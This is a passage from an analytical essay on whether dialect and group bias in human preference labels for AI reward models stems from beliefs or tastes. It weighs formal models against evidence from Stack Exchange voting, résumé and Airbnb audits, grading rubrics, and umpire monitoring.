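All of this assumes equally good responses, and many pairs aren't like that. In mathematics or code, a pair often consists of one answer that works and one that doesn't. If the favoured response is better by Δ (a negative number if it is worse), its win rate becomes

$$P(\text{favoured response wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_q\, d + c\,(\tau_q + \tau_\eta) + \tau_\eta\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2\tau_\eta}}\right)$$

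Suppose the group cue is on the better response in half the pairs and on the worse one in the other half, so that quality favours neither side overall. At a precision of 4, the belief of 0.2 causes a label skew of 2.8 percentage points when the responses are equally good, 1.0 points when one is better by one unit, and 0.05 points when it is better by two. The taste of 0.1 causes skews of 7.0, 2.6 and 0.13 points in the same three cases. The raters are equally biased in each case, but the skew shrinks because their bias rarely changes the winner when one response is obviously better.

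The main problem in comparing checkable tasks with open-ended ones is that the quality gap between responses may also differ. If the essays were close in quality and the arithmetic pairs matched right answers with wrong ones, a researcher could find a large skew in essays and almost none in arithmetic even if raters could judge both equally well. The researcher might then mistake this result for support for the theory. A fair test holds the quality gap fixed. In code, for instance, it could use two programs that pass the same tests and are equally readable, with a group cue in the comments of one.

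Holding the gap fixed at a large value causes a different problem. The next table shows the skew in percentage points for the same two raters, first when the responses are equally good and then when the gap is one unit.

| Signal precision | Belief, equal quality | Taste, equal quality | Belief, gap of 1 | Taste, gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.1 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
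| 4 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

When two responses differ in quality by one unit, the skew from taste falls as precision rises, much as the skew from belief does, because a rater who can clearly see a big difference in quality will choose the better response despite a small dislike. Only near-ties distinguish the two motives. I would therefore give little weight to evidence of statistical discrimination in preference labels that comes from pairs of clearly unequal quality.

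Researchers also cannot find near-ties by looking for pairs that split the raters evenly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A fluent answer with a subtle error may tie with a correct one because few raters notice the error. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus the product of the rater's attention and the true difference in value. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate these three quantities. The examples above illustrate the problem. At a precision of 1, a win rate of 55.6 percent could come from a belief of 0.2, a taste of 0.1, or a real quality advantage of 0.2 with no bias. Researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same labels, such as test results or the verdict of experts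 who had time to check.

The usual checks on a reward model's fit can also miss a default tendency. Xing shows that if attention is uniform, a consistent liking for familiar formats fits the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, as an amount added to the score of every response with that format. A consistent dislike of a dialect would fit in the same way, so the reward model could predict raters' choices very well and still score the dialect lower for reasons unrelated to quality.

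### Hard to see, or no right answer?

Signal precision can be high even in open-ended tasks. When a rater compares two short poems, "quality" may mean only how much the rater enjoys each one, which the rater knows quite well after reading both. A belief about who writes good poems would then have little effect on the rater's judgment of quality. A dislike of the dialect could still decide the choice, especially if the rater enjoyed the poems about equally.

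A long answer about a rare disease is the opposite case, because a rater without medical training has little to judge it by beyond fluency, length and tone. The theory predicts more skew from beliefs here than for the poems, even though most people would call the poems the more subjective task. Similarly, a program with tests is easy to judge only for raters who run the tests or see the results. The prediction depends on what the rater knows when choosing, not on whether somebody else could check the answer.

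This argument is weaker if enjoyment itself depends on expectations, so that a rater who expects a poem to be dull finds it dull. Such a belief would act like a taste in the model, and telling the rater more about the poem might not weaken it.

### When raters read one dialect less well

So far both responses have had equally precise signals, but a rater who seldom encounters African American English may miss its nuances and judge content in it less accurately. Suppose such a rater dislikes neither dialect and expects the same average quality from both, but has a signal precision of 4 for standard American English and 1 for African American English. A rater who allows for the difference in precision gives the signal a weight of 0.8 for the standard American English response and 0.5 for the African American English one.

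If both responses are one unit better than the rater expects, the rater's assessment averages 0.5 above the expected level for the response in African American English and 0.8 above it for the other, and the response in African American English wins only 32 percent of the time. If both are one unit worse than expected, it wins 68 percent of the time, just as Aigner and Cain's less reliable test helped low scorers. It wins half the time when both are of the expected quality, and the skew averages to zero over good and bad pairs.

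Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, describes an equivalent problem in hiring experiments, which Heckman and Siegelman raised in 1993. If two groups have the same average productivity but one varies more in ways the application doesn't show, matched applications with weak qualifications will seem to reveal discrimination against the less variable group, and those with strong qualifications will seem to reveal discrimination against the more variable group. Neumark proposes varying the qualifications within the study, assuming that they affect perceived productivity equally in both groups. Similarly, the same raters might appear biased against a dialect in a study of preference labels that used only excellent responses, and biased in its favour in one that used only poor responses.

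But raters may not allow for their own poor reading. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies an evaluator who picks the candidates with the highest estimates, regardless of how noisy each estimate is. When the evaluator selects fewer than half the candidates, the group with noisier estimates gets more than its share of places, because more of its members look exceptional by luck. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) summarises a result that a Bayesian evaluator does the opposite and selects too few from that group. When the evaluator who ignores noise selects exactly half the candidates, neither group gains.

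Picking one of two responses means selecting half of them, so a rater who ignores the noise in their own judgments will pick each of two equally good responses half the time, whatever their quality. This even split depends on there being only two responses. If the same rater picks the best of four equally good responses, and only one is in a dialect the rater reads poorly, that response's chance of being picked rises from 25 percent towards 50 percent as the rater's judgment of it gets noisier.

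In a paired comparison, neither response has to clear a bar, so one mechanism that may widen gaps in hiring doesn't carry over to preference labels. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of evaluative discretion in which employers call back only applicants whose estimated productivity clears a high bar. Both groups are equally productive, but subjective impressions of minority applicants are noisier. If the bar is one standard deviation above the average, and the noise in the overall assessment has a variance of 1 for the majority and 2 for the minority, the callback rates are 7.9 and 4.2 percent. More reliance on subjective impressions adds more noise for the minority and so tends to widen the gap. The model assumes that employers don't sufficiently discount the noisier impressions when they combine them with objective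 evidence, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that fully optimal updating would weaken or reverse the prediction.

Paired labels alone may not show whether raters assess a dialect lower on average or only with more noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairwise preferences cannot identify both the average and the spread of a reward, but that adding judgements of individual responses against two different thresholds makes both identifiable. Developers could ask raters which response they prefer, and also whether each one is acceptable and whether it is excellent.

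Poor reading can do harm without any skew. If raters skim both responses whenever the *user* writes in a certain dialect, and precision falls from 4 to 1 for both, a response that is better by one unit wins 76 percent of the time instead of 92 percent. Neither response has an unfair advantage, but the labels for those users are worse and give a reward model less information.

### Raters from different groups

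These formulas don't include the rater's own group, so the basic model predicts differences between rater groups only if the groups hold different beliefs. If one group believes that responses with some cue are worse by 0.2 and another believes there is no difference, their labels should differ by 11.1 points at a precision of 0.25 but by only 2.8 points at a precision of 4.

Raters' choices may also differ because some raters judge responses in a dialect more accurately than others. In the hiring model in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination* (Cornell and Welch, 1996), employers who judge their own group more accurately tend to hire from that group when choosing from a large pool. The effect would be different with only two candidates. Raters who read African American English fluently would choose evenly between equally good responses, while the less fluent Bayesian rater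 above would choose the dialect response 32 percent of the time when both responses are good and 68 percent when both are poor. Compared with that rater, the fluent raters would seem biased towards the dialect in good pairs and against it in poor ones.

A difference in what groups of raters want from a chatbot, such as more or less formality, would neither confirm nor refute the theory.

### Predictions

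1. If only the user's stated group changes, and both responses suit that user equally well, the labels should not change. A consistent shift would count against this, unless raters believed that one of the responses suited the user better.

2. If one of two equally good responses has a group cue and raters hold a belief about that group, label skew should shrink as raters learn more about quality, with the task and instructions unchanged. Quadrupling the precision should roughly halve a small skew. A skew that persisted or grew once raters knew the responses were equally good would point to taste instead.

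3. The skew should favour whichever group raters expect to produce better responses. If researchers measured those expectations beforehand and they didn't predict the direction, belief would be a poor explanation.

4. At a fixed signal precision, skew should be largest in near-ties and almost disappear when one response is far better. This holds for belief and taste alike, so it can't distinguish them. An equally large skew at every quality gap would mean that raters do not weigh quality against the cue in the way the model assumes.

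5. With equal quality gaps, beliefs should cause more skew in long factual answers that raters cannot verify than in short pieces they read for enjoyment. The opposite ordering would suggest that loose criteria matter more than missing information.

6. If raters allow for reading a dialect less accurately, responses in it should lose too often among good pairs and win too often among poor ones. A skew in the same direction at every quality level would not fit this explanation, and would suggest a belief about the average or a taste.

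7. Raters from different groups should treat a group cue differently only if they differ in their beliefs, their tastes or how accurately they read the responses. Differences that remained among raters matched on all three would be evidence of something the model leaves out.

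## What audit studies show about information and discretion

Economists have tested for discrimination mostly with audit studies, which are field experiments using matched applications or posts that differ only in the group their author appears to belong to. Most audits measure one gap in one setting, so they can't show whether the gap comes from evaluators' beliefs about the group or from distaste for it. A few also vary how much discretion evaluators have or how much information they get.

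### The Mathematics Stack Exchange experiment

The closest test of the theory took place on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a website where users ask and answer mathematics questions. Each post shows its author's username and reputation score, and users vote posts up or down anonymously. An upvote on a question adds five points to its author's reputation, an upvote on an answer adds ten, and a downvote subtracts two.

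Under the site's guidelines, voters should judge a question by whether it is interesting, useful or well researched, and an answer only by whether it is correct. Bohren and Imas classed questions as more subjective than answers in *Mitigating Gender Bias* (2015), the plan they registered before the experiment, so they didn't pick this contrast after seeing the votes.

Bohren and colleagues wrote 280 original questions, at advanced undergraduate to early graduate level, and assigned them at random to accounts with male or female usernames. Half of the accounts were new. Research assistants had already earned at least 100 reputation points on each of the others, and the team then reassigned those usernames at random so that men's and women's records were equally hard to earn. For answers, one assistant wrote a reply to a newly posted question, and another posted it from a new account. The writer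 didn't know the account's gender. The team counted the votes on each post after seven days.

The table shows the male advantage, which is the average for male usernames minus the average for female ones. The standard errors in parentheses measure how much each estimate would vary from sample to sample. By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

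| Type of post | Number | Male advantage in points | Male advantage in net votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, new accounts | 135 | −1.38 (0.97) | −0.31 (0.17) |
| Questions, new accounts | 135 | 2.86 (1.32) | 0.58 (0.27) |
| Questions, established accounts | 138 | −3.16 (1.37) | −0.62 (0.28) |

On new accounts, questions earned 4.68 points under female usernames and 7.54 under male ones, while answers showed no significant gap. The male advantage was 4.24 points larger on questions than on answers, with a standard error of 1.64. Bohren and colleagues conclude that voters acted on a belief about women rather than a dislike of them, because by Proposition 1 only discrimination based on belief should shrink when quality is easier to see, as it is for answers.

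These figures come from the January 2019 version of the paper. Bohren and colleagues reach the same conclusions in the article they published in the *American Economic Review* that October. Its online appendix has the same sample sizes, and they show there that the difference between questions and answers remains significant if they count only upvotes, or only each voter's first vote in the experiment.

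Among established accounts, the gap reversed, and questions under female usernames earned 3.16 points more. A taste against women can't explain this if it applies equally to newcomers and established users. As explained earlier, correct beliefs shared by all voters can't explain a reversal either. Bohren and colleagues therefore infer that some voters underrate women and others take that bias into account.

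The team did not find in the site's records that weak female users left sooner than weak male users. Such a difference could also have caused the reversal, because the remaining women would have been better on average. The records also suggest that it would be wrong to believe men on the site were much more able. Across the site, men's first answers earned only 0.23 points more than women's, with a standard error of 0.33.

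A taste that depends on rank is harder to rule out. Among accounts whose gender an algorithm could infer, women held 21 percent of accounts with under 100 points but 13 percent of those with 100 to 240. Voters may want to encourage the women who stay, which could reverse the gap even if voters held no false beliefs.

### Are questions and answers a fair comparison?

Net votes are a safer comparison than points because votes on questions and answers earn different numbers of points. The points reported for answers also don't fit the site's rule of ten points per upvote. Women's answers averaged 0.81 upvotes but only 4.60 points, which is closer to five points per upvote. In net votes, the male advantage was 0.89 votes larger on questions than on answers, with a standard error of 0.32.

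About a third of the 0.89 comes from women's advantage on answers. The theory doesn't predict that advantage, because a belief that men do better work should fade as quality becomes clearer, not turn into a preference for women. The advantage may be due to chance, and if the true gap on answers is zero, the only evidence left is the gap on questions, which is only just over twice its standard error.

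The size of that gap is also uncertain. In the experiment, men's questions earned 61 percent more points than women's, but across the site men's first questions earned only about 7 percent more. The site-wide comparison doesn't control for question quality, so it would understate the gap if women were posting better questions. But small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overstate it, so the true gap is probably below 61 percent.

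The contrast between questions and answers does not seem to arise because different people vote on each. The people who voted in the experiment split their votes on the site almost evenly between questions and answers. Women made up an estimated 14 percent of voters on the answers and 11 percent of voters on new accounts' questions, a difference well within sampling error.

The risk remains that voters hold different beliefs about the two tasks. They might believe, for example, that women ask less interesting questions than men but answer just as well.

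It is also unclear what information voters lack when they judge a question. In *The Puppet Race*, a blog post about Stack Exchange, jlericson (2018) calls high-quality questions "especially tricky to nail down". Users who discussed why they upvote questions mentioned research effort, importance and their own curiosity. Voters may find it hard to tell how much research went into a question, and they could use beliefs about the author to guess. But they know quite well whether a question has made them curious. If curiosity drives most votes, judging a question is like judging the short poems discussed earlier, and the gap in votes looks more like taste.

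The experiment is good evidence that a female username can reduce the votes a newcomer gets on questions, but weaker evidence that a lack of information is the reason.

### Stack Exchange votes as training data

Anthropic first trained its early reward models on data that included votes from Stack Exchange, the network this site belongs to. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) typically used millions of pairs for this first stage and thousands or tens of thousands for the fine-tuning that followed. In 2023 the AI company Hugging Face released H4 Stack Exchange Preferences, a public dataset built in a similar way.

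The largest set described here comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million pairs of responses, each pair drawn from the same Stack Exchange post, and treated the response with more net votes as the better one. In a smaller trial, they trained one model on 800,000 pairs from the whole network and another on 800,000 from its mathematics site alone. The two models predicted people's choices between chatbot responses with almost equal accuracy, 62.8 and 62.9 percent. The team later used WorldPM as a starting point for the reward model in its RLHF pipeline.

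These comparisons therefore come from votes on answers, where Bohren and colleagues found no significant gender gap, and some come from the site they studied. A biased vote would also affect the model only indirectly. The training pairs consist of a post and two responses, without usernames, so a reward model can't learn to penalise a username. It could learn to penalise a writing style more common among women if votes were biased against women who write that way.

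This is only mildly reassuring. The experiment tested answers from new accounts, whereas the training data can include answers from users at any level of reputation. Stack Exchange also has sites on cooking and parenting, where voters often can't check whether an answer is correct. The experiment didn't examine race or dialect.

Evidence from Stack Overflow, the network's programming site, is mixed. Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, studied questions that both men and women had answered, inferring gender from usernames and countries. When askers accepted a different answer from the one a language model judged best, they did not systematically favor men's or women's answers. But the models agreed with askers only 47 to 68 percent of the time, so they are a rough measure of quality. Acceptance also reflects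 one asker's choice, not the site's net votes. Amendola and colleagues cite earlier work in which men's answers tended to receive higher scores.

### What résumé audits add

Résumé audits find large gaps in callbacks where employers know little about applicants. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a name common among white or Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65 percent of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names.

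Some of the résumés were stronger, for example with more experience or fewer employment gaps. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white-sounding names but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black-sounding names, so the racial gap was wider among strong résumés.

This result is compatible with the theory, because extra experience can raise the signal of an applicant's quality without making that signal more precise. Bertrand and Mullainathan also suggest that employers with many applications may stop reading when they see a Black-sounding name. This form of the unequal attention described earlier would leave a gap however much information the résumé contained.

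For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points on average. The gap varied greatly between companies, and the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost.

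Racial gaps tended to be smaller at companies with more centralised recruiting. This fits the theory if a central office leaves local managers less room to act on their impressions. But Kline and colleagues could not assign companies to centralise, and gaps were also smaller at more profitable companies and at federal contractors. Centralisation changes who decides, so it could reduce the effect of local managers' tastes as well as their beliefs.

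### Adding and removing information

A cleaner test changes what employers know while keeping the employer and the job the same. "Ban the box" laws approximate this test because they forbid many employers to ask about criminal records on a first application. The National Research Council described in 2004 how this lack of information could hurt Black applicants. An employer who can't check for a record, but believes Black applicants are more likely to have one, may judge each of them by that belief.

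For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. At companies that had asked, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws took effect and 43 percent more afterward. Companies that had never asked served as a comparison group, so a general change in hiring is unlikely to explain the result. Agan and Starr think employers relied on exaggerated impressions of real differences in conviction rates.

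I find this stronger evidence for the theory than the Mathematics Stack Exchange result, because the task stayed the same and the missing information was closely related to the likely belief. It also shows that hiding information to make evaluations fairer can widen a gap if evaluators can still see which group someone belongs to.

Adding information has had less consistent effects. In *Ethnic Discrimination in Germany's Labour Market*, Kaas and Manger (2012) sent two applications for each of 528 student internships, one with a German-sounding name and one with a Turkish-sounding name. The German-sounding name raised the chance of a callback by about 14 percent. The difference disappeared among applications with reference letters that praised the candidate's personality. Kaas and Manger interpret this as statistical discrimination, although a favourable letter both informs the employer and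 makes the applicant look better.

Cui, Li and Zhang (2020) tried to separate these effects in *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy*, which reports experiments with 1,801 Airbnb hosts. When guests had no reviews, hosts were 19.2 percentage points less likely to accept those with African American-sounding names than those with white-sounding names. When guests had one positive review, the acceptance rates were statistically indistinguishable. Nonpositive and blank reviews also reduced the gap, so praise alone can't explain the result. Guests' own claims to be tidy and friendly did not reduce the gap.

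*Can Information Reduce Ethnic Discrimination?* (Laouénan and Rathelot, 2022) examines discrimination by Airbnb guests against hosts. Minority hosts charged about 3 percent less than other hosts for comparable listings. Laouénan and Rathelot tracked how prices changed as reviews accumulated and estimated that the gap would vanish if guests knew everything about a listing's quality. They attributed roughly three quarters of the initial gap to inaccurate beliefs. Unlike the experimenters, they didn't assign reviews at random, so their conclusion depends on a model of how guests learn.

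The main evidence on the other side comes from the Netherlands. For *Ethnic Discrimination in the Dutch Labor Market*, Thijssen, Coenders and Lancee (2021) sent 4,211 fictitious applications and found that adding personal information about the applicant did not significantly reduce discrimination. Employers in different regions and occupations also discriminated in similar ways, mainly against non-Western minorities, which is roughly what a widely shared taste for discrimination would produce.

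The results may be mixed because evaluators trust information from third parties, such as referees and earlier hosts, more than what applicants write about themselves. In the model, a claim that the evaluator doesn't believe adds no precision. If raters behave similarly, claims of accuracy in an AI response should do little to reduce skew, while a test result or an expert's verdict could do more. But the studies differ in country, market and minority group, and none was designed to compare all these sources of information.

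### When matched applications mislead

Heckman and Siegelman's objection, described earlier, applies to all of these hiring audits. If unseen qualities vary more in one group than in the other, an audit can mismeasure discrimination even when the applications are perfectly matched.

Neumark's correction starts from a simple model in which an employer calls back only applicants who seem good enough. The chance that an applicant from group *g* gets a callback is

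$$P(\text{callback}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta X - k - \gamma_g}{\sigma_g}\right)$$

Here *X* is a qualification that the researcher varies, β is its value to the employer, *k* is the threshold for a callback, and σ_g is the spread of the unseen qualities. The penalty γ_g is zero for the majority. For the minority, it measures discrimination, whether from belief or taste, and the researcher wants to estimate it.

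Suppose there is no penalty, the bar is 1.5, and an extra qualification is worth 0.5. The spread is 1 for the majority and 0.8 for the minority. Among applicants without the qualification, employers call back 6.7 percent of the majority and 3.0 percent of the minority. Among those with it, they call back 15.9 and 10.6 percent. An ordinary audit would find discrimination in both cases, although employers expect the same average from both groups and dislike neither.

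The qualification's effect on callbacks shows how the two groups' spreads differ. Converted to standard deviations, the majority's callback rate rises from −1.5 to −1.0 with the qualification, and the minority's rises from −1.875 to −1.25. The rises are 0.5 and 0.625, so the minority's spread must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8, times the majority's. Multiplying the minority's figures by 0.8 gives −1.5 and −1.0, the same as the majority's, so the estimated penalty is zero.

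Neumark applied this method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data and found, if anything, stronger evidence of discrimination against Black applicants. Better résumés helped Black applicants less in those data, which in this model implies that their spread is larger. A larger spread helps applicants when employers call back few people, so the true penalty must be larger than the raw gap. But the method assumes that employers value the qualification equally in both groups. If employers stop reading at a Black-sounding name, that assumption fails, and inattention will look like a larger spread in the estimates.

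Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to earlier studies with suitable data. Just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The housing estimates were more robust.

The objection applies to Mathematics Stack Exchange too, because a user upvotes only posts that seem good enough. To check for a difference in spread, Bohren and colleagues compared the votes on men's and women's first answers across the site, and found none. The problem is harder for audits that add information. If employers initially know less about Turkish applicants than about German ones, a reference letter may reduce the spread more for the Turkish applicants. The gap in callbacks could then change even if employers had always believed the two groups were equally good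 on average.

### From applicants to pairs of responses

An employer can call back both of two matched applicants or neither, but a rater usually has to choose one response. An employer with a slight bias may still call back both applicants, while the same bias in a rater may decide every close comparison. A callback gap of 3 percentage points therefore can't be converted into a figure for label skew.

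The group cue is also harder to isolate in a comparison of AI responses than in a résumé audit, where a researcher can change only the name. Rewriting an AI response in African American English changes words throughout the text and may also change its length or clarity, so the researcher needs separate evidence that the two versions are equally good.

These audits also didn't ask evaluators what they expected from each group, partly because people in an audit don't know they are taking part. Researchers could more easily ask raters this question.

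An experiment in *Breaking ties*, by Chan, Rai and Wang, more closely resembles a rater's choice. Participants acting as employers chose between equally qualified candidates. Men tended to break ties against women in mathematics tasks, while both men and women tended to do so against men in verbal tasks. Chan and colleagues argue that neither hostility towards the other sex nor standard statistical discrimination seems to explain this pattern.

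Their finding complicates the prediction that a skew points to taste if it persists when raters can see that two responses are equally good. Raters who know that neither response is better might still use a stereotype to break the tie. Testing the same cue in several kinds of task could help distinguish taste from stereotyping. A general dislike of a dialect should count against it in every task, whereas a stereotype about what its speakers do well could favour it in some tasks and count against it in others.

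## What happens to group gaps when standards are tightened or judges are monitored

The audits of employers and Airbnb hosts mostly changed what evaluators knew about a person. Other studies changed the standard evaluators applied, the order in which they received information, or the chance that someone would check their verdict. If one of these changes narrows a gap, evaluators' discretion probably helped cause the gap. But people who act on a belief about a group and people who dislike the group may both discriminate less under a tighter standard.

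### A rubric for teachers

*Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation* (Quinn, 2020) describes an online experiment in which 1,549 teachers read a child's account of an event. The text was identical for all of them except that the child's brother was called Dashawn in one version and Connor in the other, to suggest a Black or a white author. On one scale, teachers compared the writing with grade level and decided for themselves what that meant. The other scale was a rubric that defined what a good account should contain.

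Teachers using a grade-level scale were 4.7 percentage points more likely to rate the writing at or above grade level if the author seemed to be white, according to The Hechinger Report. Quinn found no evidence of racial bias when teachers used the rubric. About 37 percent of teachers thought the writing met the rubric's standard, according to Education Week (2020).

The gap under the rubric could still be more than zero. If half the teachers read each version and 37 percent passed the writing, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points. Even an estimate of exactly zero would then be compatible with a true gap of 4 points, almost as large as the gap on the vague scale. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that teachers discriminate when the scale is vague than that a rubric stops them from discriminating.

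If the rubric did help, there are at least two possible reasons. The first is statistical discrimination. "Grade level" can mean the child's general ability, and one piece of writing is a noisy signal of that, so a teacher who believes that Black children write less well on average might rely on that belief. With the rubric, the teacher judges the text itself, which they have just read. The second is that the vague scale lets a teacher who dislikes Black pupils hold them to a slightly higher standard without noticing or having to defend it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the rubric gave teachers no new information about the child.

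Quinn also found no evidence that teachers with more negative racial attitudes showed larger gaps. This is weak evidence against taste-based discrimination. It would be stronger if the experiment had also measured what teachers expected of Black and white children's writing.

In *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, Quinn (2021) recommends setting specific criteria in advance, which may do more in the short run than current anti-bias training. That advice could be sound whichever explanation is right.

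### Criteria that move to fit a candidate

Setting criteria in advance matters most when evaluators would otherwise choose criteria to suit the person they already want. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to evaluate a man or a woman for police chief, with either street experience or formal education. Participants gave more importance to whichever strengths the man had, though they did not see him as tougher or better educated than a woman with the same file. When participants committed to their criteria before learning the candidate's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

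The participants saw the same qualities in both candidates but changed how much weight they gave those qualities. This is not statistical discrimination in the economists' sense. If participants had used a stereotype to fill in missing information about a woman's toughness, they would have rated her as less tough.

The finding did not hold up well in a later, much larger replication that combined the main materials from this experiment and a 2007 follow-up. This time, male evaluators favoured the female candidate, and the candidate's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Among participants who considered themselves especially objective, the criteria shifted in favour of women. Attitudes may have changed in 15 years, or participants may have guessed what the experiment was about and tried not to seem sexist. The original samples were small, so the first result may also have been due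 to chance.

The replication did not repeat the test of committing to criteria first, but Ebersole (2019) did, in an experiment about research on day care and home care. Participants tended to reject the methods of studies that contradicted their beliefs unless they had first chosen which method they considered most valid. A reanalysis found that participants' beliefs, rather than the results they hoped for, drove their judgements. Committing to criteria early may therefore limit the influence of beliefs as well as wishes, so a gap that disappears after such a commitment was not necessarily caused by taste.

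### Clear and ambiguous candidates

In *Aversive Racism and Selection Decisions* (Dovidio and Gaertner, 2000), white students evaluated a Black or a white applicant whose qualifications were strong, weak or ambiguous. Race made no significant difference when the qualifications were strong or weak, but students judged the Black applicant less favourably than the white one when the qualifications were ambiguous. The pattern appeared in data from both 1989 and 1999.

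Dovidio and Gaertner attribute this to aversive racism, their name for the subtle prejudice described earlier. In their account, it affects a decision only when people can find another reason for the decision, as they can when a file is ambiguous.

The pattern can arise without an excuse, however, and even if evaluators assess all applicants equally precisely. Suppose evaluators recommend everyone whose assessment passes a bar, the noise in the assessment has a standard deviation of 1, and evaluators subtract 0.3 from every Black applicant's assessment. Among applicants 2 points above the bar, 97.7 percent of white applicants and 95.5 percent of Black applicants are recommended. At the bar, the rates are 50 and 38 percent, and at 2 points below it, they are 2.3 and 1.1 percent. The same penalty changes many decisions only near the bar, much as a small bias among raters changes the most choices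 when two options are nearly tied.

A better test would compare applicants with average marks on every criterion to applicants who are excellent on half the criteria and poor on the rest. Their overall merit could be the same, but evaluators would have more room to choose which criteria count when judging the mixed files. A larger racial gap for the mixed files would support the idea that evaluators use loose criteria as cover for discrimination.

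### Learning the group last

Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2022), in *Contrast-Biased Evaluation*, used invented groups to rule out taste-based discrimination. Their 241 online participants each estimated the scores of 75 fictitious people, who belonged to an orange group averaging 60 or a green group averaging 40. Scores in both groups had a standard deviation of 10. For each person, a grid with as many black dots as the person's score flashed on the screen for a quarter of a second. This was too brief to count the dots, so the grid gave only a noisy signal of the score. Accurate estimates improved participants' chances of a $20 bonus, and they saw the true score after each estimate.

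In the main version, participants learned the person's group and then saw the dots. The other versions reversed the order, showed each participant only one group, or never revealed the group. The table covers the second half of the session. Its last column, calculated from the published estimates, shows the gap between the estimates for an orange person and a green person who both have a true score of 50.

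| Version | Average error, green | Average error, orange | Gap at a true score of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, then dots | −1.7 | +1.8 | 7.1 |
| Dots, then group | −0.3 | +0.2 | 3.9 |
| One group throughout | +0.4 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| Group never revealed | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

Only the errors in the top row differ significantly from zero. When participants knew the group first, they seem to have overestimated the number of dots for orange people and underestimated it for green people. Esponda and colleagues call this contrast-biased evaluation, because people misread evidence about an individual in the direction in which that person's group differs from another.

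About half of the 7.1-point gap comes from this misreading, which the standard model of statistical discrimination leaves out. The other half is ordinary statistical discrimination, since participants gave the group average a weight of 0.16 to 0.20. An ideal estimator with equally noisy eyesight would have given it about 0.44 and produced a gap of nearly 9 points, so participants discriminated less than the standard model predicts. The misreading made their estimates less accurate, so removing it would reduce discrimination without reducing accuracy.

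Showing the dots first reduced the misreading over all 75 rounds but did not eliminate it. Even in the second half, 63 percent of participants who saw the dots first misread in the expected direction, compared with 75 percent in the main version and 49 percent of those who never learned the group. These participants also received the right answer after every estimate, which people who rate AI responses rarely do.

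The experiment by Esponda and colleagues is the cleanest evidence of statistical discrimination among the experiments on standards and scrutiny. Participants presumably had no feelings about orange and green people, yet they used group averages to fill in what they couldn't see. The experiment shows that people do this when they know the true averages and earn money for accuracy, but it didn't measure what raters believe about any real group. Esponda and colleagues flashed the dots for the same time in every version, so they did not test whether the gap grows as the signal gets worse.

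Misreading also complicates separating belief from taste by measuring a gap at two levels of signal precision. In Esponda and colleagues' model, people misread noisier signals more, so better information also shrinks the part of the gap caused by misreading. If misreading is as strong as they estimated and the signal precisions are 1 and 4, an analyst who ignored it would estimate a believed difference of 1 point as about 1.15 points and find a taste of 0.05 where there was none.

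When collecting preference labels, developers can easily change the order in which raters see information in some cases, but in others it's impossible. They could hide the names in two stories until the rater has judged the plots. They can't hide the dialect of a response in African American English, because it is in the words the rater has to read. Showing that response beside one in standard American English also prompts the rater to contrast the two, which seems to cause the misreading.

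### Umpires under cameras

In baseball, the umpire behind home plate decides whether a pitch the batter doesn't swing at is a strike or a ball. The rules define the strike zone exactly, but the umpire has only a moment to judge. During the 2000s, some ballparks had a system called QuesTec that tracked each pitch so the league could check the umpire's calls.

*Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) found that umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers of a different race or ethnicity from their own, using data from 2004 to 2008. The study found the effect only in ballparks without cameras monitoring the umpires, at poorly attended games, and on pitches that could not decide the batter's turn. In a summary of the study, SMU, the university of one of the researchers, described the direct impact as minimal and said that the pattern in unmonitored parks held for white, Hispanic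 and Black umpires.

Cameras and crowds don't help an umpire see the ball. They raise the cost of a wrong call, and a small addition to Bohren and colleagues' model suggests what that should do. Their evaluator reports the expected quality of the work minus a taste *c*. Suppose monitoring adds a second penalty, *M* times the squared distance between the verdict and the truth. The best assessment is then

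$$\text{assessment} = \text{expected quality} - \frac{c}{1+M}$$

With a taste of 0.2, the gap falls from 0.2 without monitoring to 0.1 when *M* is 1 and 0.05 when it is 3. Monitoring doesn't change the gap from a belief, because the evaluator is already trying to get the expected quality right. Better information has the opposite effect, reducing the gap from a belief but not the gap from a taste.

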